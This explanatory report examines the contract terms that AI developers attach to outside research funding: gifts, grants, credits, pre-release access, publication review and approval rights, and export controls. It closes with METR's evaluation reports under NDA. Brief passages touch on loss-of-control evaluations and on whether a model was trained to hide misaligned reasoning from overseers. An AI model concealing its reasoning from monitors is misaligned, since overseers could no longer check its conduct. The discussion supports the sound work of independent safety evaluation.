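# Contract Terms Attached to AI Developers' Funding of Outside Research

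## How AI developers fund outside research, and how a contract can discourage findings

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), support research by outsiders. These include psychologists who study how chatbots affect their users, nonprofits that test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and biologists who want help with their data. The companies provide money, free use of a model, or access to a model before its release. Most of this support comes with terms on what the researcher may publish, what they must keep secret, who owns the results and when the company may end the arrangement.

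The terms matter most when the findings are bad for the company that funded the research. If a university takes OpenAI's money to study ChatGPT and finds that it harms people, what happens next depends partly on a contract that few readers of the study will ever see.

The developer usually contracts with an institution, such as a university or nonprofit, and the researcher who does the work may not be a party to the contract. Google's application terms for its academic research awards bind both the applicant and their organisation. The payer can be Google itself, a subsidiary or affiliate, or a donor-advised fund, which is a charity that holds and pays out a donor's money. So a researcher may have to keep a promise that someone else made to a payer the researcher did not expect.

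### The forms of support

A gift is money that a company gives to a university or nonprofit without any enforceable duty to deliver something in return. Google's *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security* award, for example, is an unrestricted gift of up to $100,000, meant to cover about a year's work. It is one of the academic awards through which Google supported 56 projects in 2025. Amazon's awards to academics are similar. They are typically $70,000 to $80,000 in cash, according to the University of Central Florida's notice *Call for proposals*. Amazon keeps no intellectual property rights in the work.

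A grant agreement is a contract that releases money for a stated project on stated conditions. For example, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces a funding call worth up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents from different organisations interact. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists individual awards of up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier. Google DeepMind shares the call with the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and a British government funder, so a winner's contract may well be with a funder that is not an AI developer. OpenAI runs grant programmes alone, including a $5 million programme on AI and teen development.

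Larger collaborations tend to need a sponsored research agreement, a negotiated contract between a company and a university for a defined piece of research, usually with publication and ownership clauses. The University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* describes a partnership that resembles one, bringing research funding, computing power and joint projects to the campus. The partnership is part of NextGenAI, an OpenAI programme, and Michigan receives a share of the programme's $50 million. Google has a multi-year research agreement with a centre at the University of Cambridge that includes AI ethics and safety.

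Commissioned work is work that a company orders and pays for, and usually owns. It includes much outside safety testing, as well as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from the research group Epoch AI. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the tester is a "Supplier" and the test results are "Supplier Work Product", which are terms from procurement rather than research grants. The sums can be very large. A September 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Partnerships* page describes independent evaluation of its models with the consulting firm Accenture, in which both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That money is for building capacity, so it doesn't indicate the price of any one study.

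Credits are free or prepaid use of a developer's models, given in place of money. OpenAI offers them through its Researcher Access Program, and Anthropic gives up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science program. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (October 2026) describes the program's expansion to 20 foundations, institutions and research groups.

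Forms of funding can overlap. *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*, from the University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute, describes a gift that consists entirely of credits. The institute awards them through a competition with a scientific review panel, which puts some distance between the company and the choice of projects, although every winner still works on Anthropic's models.

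Pre-release access is permission to test a model before the public can use it. It is easier to measure by the number of testers and the depth of their access than in dollars. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it gave more than 100 outside testers access to various versions of the model for several months, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Some organisations got deeper access to GPT-5 the next year. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers in cybersecurity and biosafety worked on versions with and without safety measures, and several groups could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

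### Why companies attach terms

Competition explains much of why AI developers restrict what outside researchers can publish. AI companies used to let their scientists publish freely, partly to attract them. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that by early 2024, top firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic told Albergotti that it would keep publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. A company that restricts its own staff in this way is unlikely to give outside testers more freedom with the same information.

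Another difficulty is that unreleased products change. A tester who finds a fault in an early version may publish a finding that is no longer true of the model on sale. That is a fair reason for a company to want to see the manuscript, and OpenAI cites it for checking outside reports for factual accuracy as well as for confidential information.

Users' data need protection for a different reason. Researchers who study real chatbot conversations read messages that people wrote without expecting researchers to see them, and the company has made its own promises to those people.

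Publishing research in full can also be dangerous. OpenAI has let biology experts question a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, even a harmful one, to see how much it could help a novice. A full transcript of a successful session would be unsafe to put online. The same concern affects who gets support and for what. Anthropic puts applications for AI for Science credits through a biosecurity assessment, and it blocks professional biology queries on its Claude Fable models.

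Finally, a company that funds a project wants evidence that the work was done. Public and private grants ordinarily require reports, budgets and milestones. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI said it was looking for clear deliverables, such as datasets and scoring guides, that could inform its own safety work.

Some terms have little to do with protection. Under the AI for Science rules, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in August, the company may use recipients' names and photographs in its advertising, and recipients take part in research interviews. These are modest conditions for free credits, but a researcher who later criticises the company may not want to appear in its promotional material.

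Most of these reasons are good, but problems arise when a company drafts a clause much more broadly than its reason requires. For example, a term meant to prevent publication of instructions for making a virus may also cover an embarrassing error rate.

### Four ways a clause can chill research

A chilling effect is the loss of research or candour because people fear a contractual consequence, whether or not anyone ever imposes it. Even if a company sincerely intends never to use a power in a contract, that power can still change what people write.

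The most restrictive clauses let the funder block publication. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, a tester may use its results for noncommercial research and academic publication, but must first submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says the review is for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit refusals to those grounds, so testers have to rely on the company's account of how it uses this power.

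That account has some support. OpenAI points to reports published after its review, including one on GPT-5 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one on the o1 model by the safety group Apollo Research. These reports are decent evidence that testers can get approval, but they don't show how many reports OpenAI turned down or what testers left out of the drafts they submitted.

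Delaying publication is sometimes as effective as forbidding it, though it looks milder. Most people want to know about a model's faults in the weeks when they are deciding whether to use it. Half a year later, the developer may have replaced the model and can truthfully reply that the finding is out of date. Delay also harms doctoral students more than professors, because students need the paper to graduate or find a job. A contract can cause delay without mentioning it, by requiring the developer's approval but setting no deadline for an answer.

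A clause can also threaten the researcher's money or access. Under Anthropic's rules for AI for Science, the company may cancel, change or suspend the programme at its sole discretion, and participants give up any claim arising from that. The rules do not link withdrawal to a researcher's findings, but discretion this wide would allow it, which could make a laboratory halfway through a long series of experiments on Claude wary of reporting unfavourable results. OpenAI partly addresses this concern for its testers by pledging that payment never depends on the results of an assessment, and some testers decline payment altogether. The pledge covers payment for the current work but not whether the tester gets early access to the next model.

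Finally, a contract can lead researchers to censor themselves or avoid a question. They report the average and leave out the worst case, drop a sentence that might count as confidential, or choose a topic that poses no risk to the funder. Self-censorship leaves no letter of refusal or deleted paragraph behind, so it is the hardest effect to measure and probably the easiest to underrate. Vague clauses make it worse, because careful researchers who cannot tell what is forbidden will avoid anything that might be.

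Researchers can censor themselves even when no contract restricts them. Google states in its *Application Companion*, a 2026 guide for applicants, that awards paid as unrestricted gifts carry "no legal requirements" once it has selected a project. A professor with such a gift may still hope for another next year, and Google also pairs its academic awardees with a sponsor from its own research staff. Any resulting caution comes from the money and the relationship, so rewording the contract will not remove it. A researcher or university can, however, read the contract's clauses in advance and try to change them.

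### Four questions for any clause

A reader can test any clause that gives a company some power over research by asking who may act, on what grounds and by what date, and what the researcher can do about it.

"Who" means a named office or role, since a research team and a communications department will read the same manuscript differently. "Grounds" means the list of reasons the company may rely on and whether that list is exhaustive. The date covers how long the company has and what happens if it misses the deadline.

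Before signing, a researcher or their university can ask for different terms. In spring 2026 the University of California, Irvine could not apply to a Google.org funding call on AI for science until Google had changed its terms to address some of the university's legal and institutional concerns, as Warner, the university's senior director of sponsored projects, told colleagues. A lone applicant has much less bargaining power. OpenAI's mental health funding call, for example, drew more than 1,000 entries for $2 million. After signing, the researcher has only the remedies the contract provides, such as a right to publish if the company does not answer, or a neutral person to settle a dispute.

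Here is an invented clause, which comes from no real agreement:

> Recipient shall submit any proposed publication arising from the Project to the Company. Recipient shall not publish until the Company has confirmed that the publication is consistent with its legitimate interests.

The clause lets "the Company" act, which could mean anyone from a scientist to a lawyer to the head of public relations. The company may act to protect its "legitimate interests", which include its reputation, so the clause covers accurate but unflattering results. It sets no deadline, so the researcher can only wait or ask again. Its two sentences let the company both block and delay publication, which gives anyone who has read them carefully a reason to avoid awkward questions.

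A hypothetical clause could give the company's research partnerships office 30 days to request the removal of the company's confidential information, and leave the author free to publish if no request arrived. The company would keep nearly everything it could reasonably want, but it could no longer stop a paper because it disliked the findings. How much it could still remove would depend on how the contract defines confidential information.

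### Where the evidence comes from

Most signed agreements between developers and researchers are not public, and some researchers are not allowed to publish theirs. In the excerpts OpenAI released, the definition of confidential information includes the agreement's own terms and conditions. Outsiders therefore learn about these agreements mostly from three sources, each with its own bias.

Published programme rules, such as those for Anthropic's AI for Science, are complete and easy to check, but a university with a good legal office may have negotiated different terms. Disclosures by recipients include only what they were willing or allowed to share, often after a controversy forced them to. Released contracts are the most direct evidence of the terms, but they are rare. OpenAI's excerpts are valuable because they are actual contract language, but OpenAI chose them, left out parts and calls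 them illustrative.

Another released contract, the services agreement between the California State University system and OpenAI (CSU, 2026), shows what terms a very large customer can obtain. It declares "null and void" all click-through terms and terms of use, the standard conditions that an individual user accepts by ticking a box. The agreement is a purchase of services, not research funding, so it cannot show what a funded researcher signs.

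## Finding out what kind of award it is and which terms apply

Before reading any clause on publication or secrecy, a researcher has to know what kind of award it is, which legal entity will pay it and which documents will bind them. It also helps to mark the documents that the funder can rewrite without asking, because a promise in one of those protects the researcher less than the same promise in a signed contract. Most of this takes more persistence than legal training, since funders tend to publish the size of an award well before they show anyone its terms.

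### Gifts and conditional awards

The same words can commit a researcher to different things depending on the type of award. In its academic research awards, which invited proposals on quantum computing in 2026, Google asks every applicant how they plan to share their code, data and other output. If the award is an unrestricted gift, Google treats the answer as "simply a statement of your current intentions". Awards that require a specific product or method are usually not gifts, and for those Google makes open-sourcing the results a condition of the funding unless it agrees otherwise with the recipient.

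Google's remark that gifts carry "no legal requirements" appears in the same instruction about sharing output, so the safest reading is that Google won't enforce the sharing plan. Google's application terms still bind the university, whether or not the eventual award is a gift.

These application terms give Google a perpetual licence to copy, adapt and publish the application to evaluate it and announce the funding. The university gives up any claim against Google over the application materials, even for misuse of a trade secret, so Google warns applicants to leave out anything confidential. The university also warrants that it knows of no potential conflict of interest and that it has not agreed to do business with Google as a condition of the award. Disputes go to arbitration (a private hearing in place of a court case) near San Jose, with each side paying half the cost, and Google's total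 liability is capped at $10,000. The university must also indemnify Google (cover its losses and legal costs) against claims that arise from accepting or using "any Support", which Google does not define. A public university must indemnify Google only as far as the university's own policies allow.

None of these terms restricts publication, so a professor could take the gift and publish a damaging paper about a Google product without breaching them. The terms matter more for who submits the application, because that person warrants that they have authority to act for the university, and a professor often doesn't. Google also seems to have reused the text, since it directs applicants to a portal whose address appears to belong to a different programme, its AI for science challenge. A university officer who finds a term unsuitable therefore has good reason to ask whether Google meant to include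 it, and UC Irvine's experience with Google.org suggests that asking can work.

OpenAI's Superalignment grants are harder to classify. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on keeping AI systems safe once they become far more capable than people. Laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, according to *Super alignment Fast Grants*, a University of Nairobi notice to its researchers. OpenAI told applicants that winners would sign a standard grant agreement, but that universities would generally receive the money as what they call a "gift".

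OpenAI linked to a 2023 template of the standard agreement. It called the template an illustration and said it would often negotiate different wording with winners. A search for the template by name turns up no public copy, so outsiders can't tell what terms the nonprofits and individual researchers accepted on publication, secrecy or ownership.

The universities' position was not entirely clear either. OpenAI asked all grantees for a short quarterly email and expected them to make their results public. It planned to pay some multi-year grants in yearly instalments after a "lightweight review of progress", so a university with one of these grants had a gift for the first year but could only hope for the second year's money. Whether a university had to send the emails would depend on the gift letter. If the letter repeated the requests as conditions, the award was closer to a grant agreement,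 even if the university recorded it as a gift.

### Which entity pays

Several legal entities use the name "OpenAI", and the one named in the announcement may not be the one that pays. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit business. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit reported 14 Superalignment grants totaling about $4.9 million. Thirteen went to academic institutions and one to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The grants ranged from $102,000 for the University of Michigan to $950,000 each for Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

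That is only about half of the $10 million. The rest may have come from another OpenAI entity or from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who was OpenAI's partner in the programme. It may also have been paid in a different year, or OpenAI may never have awarded it. Two winners in the same programme may have had different payers, and may well have had different paperwork. In the return, OpenAI explained that the nonprofit decides whether to require a written agreement or regular reports based on the grantee, the type of grant and the amount.

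OpenAI has made its more recent research grants through its for-profit company. OpenAI Group PBC (a public benefit corporation, meaning a company with a stated public purpose) funds the grants in OpenAI's *AI and Mental Health Grant Program* (2025) and the 2026 teen development grants. The OpenAI Foundation gives separately. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Foundation's first round of community grants was unrestricted, although OpenAI asked for proposals on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the round gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits. The company's research grants may not come on the same terms.

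The payer also determines what the public can check. An American charity's tax return, which anyone may inspect, must name every domestic organisation that received more than $5,000 from the charity. A company has no such duty for its grants. A reader can therefore check the funding statement in a 2024 Superalignment paper by looking up the grant, but for a mental health or teen development grant they would have to rely on what OpenAI and the researchers disclose.

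The payer can also change after the researcher signs. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity grant program terms* require a recipient to get written consent before transferring the contract, but allow OpenAI to transfer it "without restriction".

### Terms that arrive after selection

Unusually, applicants to the cybersecurity programme can read its terms in advance. In its mental health call, OpenAI described the topics, the outputs it hoped for and the grant size ($5,000 to $100,000), but gave no terms on publication or ownership.

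The teen development programme is larger. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million in total, with up to $1 million per project, for independent research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. Applications closed on October 6, and OpenAI was due to notify winners by November 13. A panel of OpenAI's experts and advisers chose among the proposals, which were limited to three pages.

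In its call, OpenAI stated that the final grant "may be subject to" a grant agreement, award letter, certification, acknowledgement or other documentation, and that winners must accept whatever those documents require. The call didn't include their text. Applicants could learn from it that OpenAI would want a final report and that publication was encouraged but not required, but not whether OpenAI would ask to see a manuscript first. By the time a winning team reads the agreement, it may have lined up schools and promised a postdoc a job, which makes it harder to refuse a clause. Applicants are better off asking for a copy before they apply, even if they learn that none exists yet.

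Under one criterion in the call, OpenAI would score each project partly on whether people could trust its results, including results that are bad for AI companies. This is a good criterion, and funders rarely write it down. But it applies only to the applicant and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything once the findings arrive. A team that scored well on independence could still receive an agreement with a broad approval right.

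Other criteria favour work that is useful to OpenAI. The company said it might prefer research involving ChatGPT, and it scored proposals partly on how well they complement its internal research agenda. There is an innocent reason to prefer research on ChatGPT, since many teenagers encounter AI there and parents would learn little from a study of an obscure chatbot. But the preference also makes unfavourable results more likely to concern OpenAI's own product, so the unpublished terms matter more than they would if the programme mostly funded studies of competitors.

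The call also limits indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for buildings and administration, to 10% of each project's grant. OpenAI's Superalignment programme instead limited universities to 10% of direct costs, which is about $9,000 less on a $1 million award. The mental health programme allowed whatever the institution's own policies permit, and Google allowed nothing for overhead in an earlier cycle of its academic awards. American research universities often charge sponsors far more than 10%, so a researcher may need the university to waive the difference. Requesting a waiver at least brings the award to an office that can read the contract.

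### Policies that a contract pulls in

An incorporated policy is a separate document that becomes part of a contract because the contract refers to it. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) incorporated several. These terms covered OpenAI's business services, including the API, through which a researcher's software sends requests to a model. Customers who signed up accepted OpenAI's service terms, its usage policies, its sharing and publication policy and "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing", which could include documents that OpenAI had not yet written.

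OpenAI has since renamed the contract the Services Agreement. The May 2025 version drops the open-ended phrase and incorporates only the three named documents, which is an improvement, but it also gives OpenAI wider grounds for suspending customers. The *Business Terms* allowed suspension for "repeated or material violations" of OpenAI's policies. The 2025 text allows it for a single violation, though OpenAI commits to helping restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

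These policies can apply to a researcher even if the grant never mentions them. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API and says that outsiders should be able to evaluate its models' weaknesses, including safety and bias problems. For publications about security or misuse, however, it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". The policy doesn't specify those actions. They could be as mild as fixing a flaw before the paper appears, but a cautious author could also read the phrase as a threat to their account.

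OpenAI can change all of this on its own. Under the May 2025 agreement it may update the contract or the policies by posting a new version on its website, and it gives 30 days' notice only when it decides, "in its sole judgment", that the change materially affects the customer. Anyone who keeps using the service accepts the change. A customer who objects may stop using the service, which in practice means stopping the experiments. The customer may also terminate the agreement, but only if OpenAI goes out of business, becomes insolvent, or commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

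Updates generally don't apply to an order form that the customer and OpenAI both signed before OpenAI gave notice of the update, unless the law requires the change or the customer starts using a new feature. A university that buys access through a signed order form can therefore keep its terms unchanged for a while, unlike a researcher who clicked "I agree" on a website. The agreement is also slightly unclear about which policies apply on a given day. Its definitions tie the policies to the date of the agreement, the latest order form or the latest renewal, but its update clause brings new versions into force as soon as OpenAI posts them. A dated copy of each version would help a researcher in a dispute.

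When the documents conflict, the order of precedence decides which terms apply. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, provide that they override the customer's main agreement. Under the May 2025 agreement, an order form ranks above the service terms, but a university that has negotiated its own contract should still have it state which document prevails. California State University avoided the problem by voiding click-through terms.

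### The documents behind one award

Suppose that a university team wins $600,000 from the teen development programme to study how 15-year-olds use a homework helper that the team builds on OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists 38 documents, most of them about things such as advertising, taxes and cookies. The team needs to find the few that apply to it.

| Document | When it binds the university | Can OpenAI change it alone? |
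|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals and the team's application | If the grant agreement refers to them | Not once a signed agreement fixes their content |
| Grant agreement, award letter, certification or acknowledgement | On acceptance | Only if the document allows it |
| Services Agreement | On clicking "I agree" or using the API | Yes, by posting a new version |
| Service terms | Through the Services Agreement | Yes, in the same way |
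| Usage policies, and sharing and publication policy | Through the Services Agreement | Yes, in the same way |
| Data processing addendum | If personal data pass through the API | Probably, as part of the Services Agreement |
| Service credit terms | If OpenAI provides credits as well as cash | Probably; OpenAI last updated them in January 2026 |

The university would be dealing with at least two OpenAI companies. The grant comes from OpenAI Group PBC, but the data processing addendum, which OpenAI (2025) incorporates into the Services Agreement, is with OpenAI OpCo, LLC. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) are also with OpenAI OpCo, and they cover credits that a customer receives as well as those it buys. A concession from the grant programme's staff would not necessarily bind the company that runs the API.

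The documents can also conflict on how the study itself may be run. In the call, OpenAI asks applicants to explain how they will handle parental consent "where appropriate", and ethics boards sometimes approve research with older teenagers without it, for instance when asking a parent could put the child at risk. But the May 2025 Services Agreement prohibits customers from letting minors use the services without the consent of a parent or guardian. A study design that satisfied both the ethics board and OpenAI's grant panel could therefore still breach the terms of the API account, and the team would find this out only by reading the Services Agreement, which is not a grant document.

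A different method would make the list much shorter. A team that interviews teenagers about their existing ChatGPT accounts may never become an OpenAI customer, and then only the grant documents would bind it. It helps to work this out while designing the study, because an experiment on the API brings in policies that an interview study can avoid.

Promises outside these documents are unreliable. The Services Agreement replaces all earlier agreements and understandings on its subject, written or spoken, and Google's application terms have a similar clause. If a programme manager says in an email that the team may publish whatever it likes, the team should ask for that permission to be included in the signed agreement.

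The list also needs rechecking during the project. OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. A change it recorded in May removed two words from a heading and didn't affect the substance. Most policy updates are probably similar, so a tracker saves researchers from rereading the whole text each time.

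### Whether a gift leaves the researcher free

As that table suggests, a gift largely solves the problem. Because no contract covers the research, the donor has no power to block or delay a paper, and the money has usually arrived before there are any findings the donor might dislike. A professor with a Google gift is in a better legal position than most outside testers of an unreleased model.

The donor still decides who gets the money. Google scores proposals on their fit with the interests of Google Research and with the company's AI principles. These criteria don't necessarily exclude criticism. The high-scoring sample answers in Google's guide for applicants include a proposal to study how young people use AI and to write policy guidelines on their safety and privacy, which could easily produce conclusions unfavorable to Google. But readers of the resulting papers cannot see which proposals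 Google rejected.

The hope of another gift probably matters more than the first selection. OpenAI offered its Superalignment fellowship, $150,000 for a graduate student, for one year "in the first instance". It hoped to continue the programme if that year went well, which OpenAI itself would judge. A student with two years of a doctorate still to fund might well have kept that in mind.

The strength of this pressure depends on the researcher's other funding and job security. Another of Google's sample answers comes from a team that had no other money for the graduate students running its study and could not say whether the study would go ahead without the award. A group like that has far more to lose from displeasing a donor than a tenured professor with several public grants. Gifts still seem better than contracts, because a disappointed donor can refuse the next payment but cannot remove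 a paragraph from a paper it has already funded.

The payment schedule also matters, because a donor making three yearly gifts of $50,000 has two chances to reconsider. A researcher who can choose is better off asking for a single gift of $150,000, which gives the donor no chance to reconsider until the money is spent.

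## Publication clauses: notice, review and approval

Grant agreements, sponsored research agreements and contracts for pre-release access often include a publication clause that gives the company some control over the paper, while gifts usually do not. Researchers should read this clause first. They can learn very little from its heading, because companies use the word "review" for everything from a courtesy copy to a veto.

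### From a courtesy copy to a veto

The mildest publication clause is a notice right, which lets the funder see a manuscript before publication but not change or block it. The funder can use the time to prepare a statement or fix a fault. For example, if researchers discover that a chatbot reveals other users' messages, everyone is better off when the developer learns of it before the public does.

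A review right lets the funder comment within a set time and ask the author to remove the funder's confidential information. The author has to consider the comments but can reject them. Requests about confidential information are harder to reject because the same contract usually forbids the author from disclosing it.

An approval right lets the funder refuse permission to publish. A contract can create one without using the word "approval". "Recipient shall not publish without prior written consent" is an approval right, and so is a promise to publish "in a form agreed by both parties", because the company can stop the paper by withholding its agreement.

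Some companies give up the right to veto a report but keep the right to require redactions. How much that matters depends on what they can remove. Redacting customers' personal data takes almost nothing useful from the reader, but a clause covering "any non-public information" can remove most of the evidence, since nearly everything a tester learns inside a company is non-public.

### Deadlines, grounds, extensions and silence

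The review period should start when the author sends the manuscript. If it starts when the company confirms receipt or decides that the submission is complete, the company controls when the period begins.

The clause should also make clear which outputs it covers. "Any disclosure" could include a seminar talk, a poster, a thesis chapter or a code repository, and a conference abstract may be due months before the paper. Peer reviewers nearly always ask for changes, and a clause that ignores revised versions lets the company argue that each one starts a new review period. It is reasonable to ask that a revision go back to the company only if it contains new company information.

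The usual grounds for objection are that the manuscript reveals confidential information the company supplied or a patentable invention. The company can fairly comment on factual accuracy, but if it can also refuse permission on that ground, it can settle every disagreement about its own product.

Most extensions give the company time to apply for a patent. In Europe, including Britain, an invention must be new on the day someone applies for the patent, so the inventor's own paper can ruin the application. American law gives the inventor a year after publishing to apply. A company that wants patents in many countries therefore has a good reason to delay a paper for the few weeks it takes to file. That reason applies only if the paper discloses an invention. A measurement of how often a model gives teenagers dangerous advice contains nothing to patent, so a well-drafted extension clause could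 not delay it.

Clauses also differ in what happens if the company does not reply. Some let the author publish once the review period ends. Others require written approval, so the author cannot publish without a reply. A clause may also set a deadline without saying what happens when it passes, which leaves the author to choose between publishing at some legal risk and sending another reminder. OpenAI's released excerpts require written approval and give no deadline, though the omitted parts might contain one.

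In a hypothetical case, a team has its results on 1 March and wants to present them at a conference with a submission deadline of 30 April, 60 days later.

| What the clause allows the company | Latest date it can hold the paper | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One week's notice | 8 March | 53 days to spare |
| 30-day review | 31 March | 30 days to spare |
| 30-day review and a further 60-day extension | 30 May | Misses by 30 days |
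| Approval with no time limit | None | Nobody can say |

The table is optimistic because it assumes that the manuscript is ready on the same day as the results. If writing takes three weeks, a 30-day review runs from 22 March to 21 April and leaves nine days. If the contract allows the review period to start from a draft, the team can recover some of this time by sending the company the tables and a rough draft early.

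When the conference is annual, missing the deadline by 30 days can delay a paper by much more than 30 days. The team could limit the damage by posting a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) on 30 May, but that would not help a doctoral student who needs an accepted paper.

### What universities accept

American research universities generally accept short reviews and refuse approval rights. The University of California's contract and grant manual bars giving a funder the final decision on what the university may publish. Stanford's policy on openness in research allows a short delay for patenting or for the sponsor's comments if there is no reason at the outset to expect the sponsor to suppress the work or impose substantive changes. Unusually, this requires the university to judge the sponsor as well as the clause.

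The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, took a similar view in its 1999 principles on sharing research tools. It accepted brief delays for patents and for checking confidential information, but called excessive delays and requirements to get publications approved unacceptable. In earlier guidance, it had treated 30 to 60 days as a reasonable delay. Company contracts commonly allow 90 days in total, so a university might well sign the 30-plus-60 clause in the example, even though the team would then miss its conference.

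In Britain the usual starting point is the Lambert Toolkit, a set of model agreements that the government publishes for universities and businesses. Under its standard procedure, the university sends the company details of what it wants to publish. The company then has a fixed period to request a delay in writing, either to seek a patent or to protect its confidential information. If no request arrives in time, the university may publish. The parties negotiate the length of each period.

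The toolkit also includes a model agreement for contract research, under which the company owns the results and the university has no general right to publish them. British universities sign such contracts, but most British universities are charities, and the Charity Commission's guidance for England and Wales expects charitable research to reach the public, allowing a reasonable delay to protect intellectual property. A university that accepts a publication ban may therefore have to treat the work as a commercial service.

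These rules protect researchers only when the university signs the contract. A professor who tests a model as a private consultant, or a nonprofit that tests it before launch, has only the publication rights the contract provides.

### Approval rights and American export controls

An approval right can also create an export-control problem for an American university. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of certain technology to other countries, and they treat its release to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A laboratory could need a government licence before sharing such technology with one of its own foreign doctoral students.

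Universities mostly avoid this through the fundamental research exclusion in 15 CFR 734.8. Technology that arises from fundamental research falls outside the Export Administration Regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion defines fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

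The same section allows a company to review a paper solely to protect patent rights, if this causes no more than a temporary delay, or solely to prevent the accidental release of proprietary information it gave the researchers. An ordinary review right fits within these limits. An approval right that lets the company refuse publication for any reason goes beyond them, and on a plain reading so does a right to refuse because the company disputes the paper's accuracy. The company may still comment on accuracy if the researchers remain free to publish.

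The exclusion's wording refers to restrictions that *researchers* have accepted. A professor who privately signs a developer's non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing information it defines as confidential, could therefore weaken the exclusion for a project even if the university's own contract contains no such restrictions. University research offices dislike side agreements partly for this reason.

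Losing the exclusion matters more for some projects than for others. A survey of teenagers' chatbot use is unlikely to produce controlled technology, but work on cyberattacks or advanced chips might. The exclusion applies again once the restrictions end, though this is little help to a foreign student who needed to see the work before then. It never covers controlled technology that the company supplies for the research, whatever the publication clause allows.

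### Duties to publish and to report early

Publication clauses can also require researchers to publish. OpenAI told applicants for its 2023 Superalignment grants that it expected them "to publish or otherwise make publicly available" their results at the end of the grant. A blog post or a public dataset would satisfy this, and researchers could hold early results until the grant ended. The wording makes no exception for unfavorable results. Whether this expectation was legally binding would depend on the grant agreement or gift letter.

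OpenAI encourages but does not require teams to publish research funded by its 2026 grants on AI and teenagers. Each team must still give OpenAI a final report with its results, their limitations and, where the evidence supports them, recommendations for policymakers and regulators. If a team doesn't publish because it loses interest or its findings are awkward, OpenAI could be the only reader of those recommendations.

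A duty to publish restrains the funder as well as the researcher, because a company that requires publication can hardly refuse permission for it. A team that expects results unfavourable to the funder should probably ask for this duty. Leaving it out can still be reasonable, since some projects fail and a study with too few participants may not deserve a paper.

The teen grants also require an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with an indication of early findings "where appropriate". The update is due seven to twenty weeks after OpenAI's deadline for notifying winners. Many teams will still be waiting for ethics approval and will have no findings to report.

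A team that has early findings would be showing them to OpenAI privately, perhaps a year before anyone else sees them. OpenAI could use them to make ChatGPT safer for teenagers sooner. It could also change the product during the study, which would make the results harder to interpret, or prepare its response before the paper is written. Clinical trials usually keep interim results from the sponsor to avoid such problems. The call does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so a team could ask for an agreement that limits the update to recruitment, ethics approval and spending until the analysis is complete.

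### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

The best evidence on how approval rights work in practice comes from the nonprofit METR. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It uses "significant free tokens" from developers, which give it free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. A developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw these tokens, making METR's work more expensive and its tests less thorough.

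METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks 12 as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR could test without asking permission because their developers let anyone download them. METR also occasionally tests other companies' models independently after release, but a nonprofit that wants to see an unreleased GPT or Claude model has to accept the company's terms.

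OpenAI approved METR's reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) before publication. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol reports both open with a notice that METR worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post. Approval does not seem to have delayed the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reports, which METR dates to the days OpenAI launched the models.

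The Codex-Max report also gives readers some idea of what confidentiality removed. METR concluded that the model, and on-trend successors over the next six months, posed low risk. It relied partly on unverified assurances from OpenAI, which it summarised in a table. Most of the summaries are informative. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. But METR's forecast also assumed an upper limit of 20 hours on the model's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time). For that assumption, the table records only that OpenAI had shared confidential information, so readers can see that they must take this step on trust.

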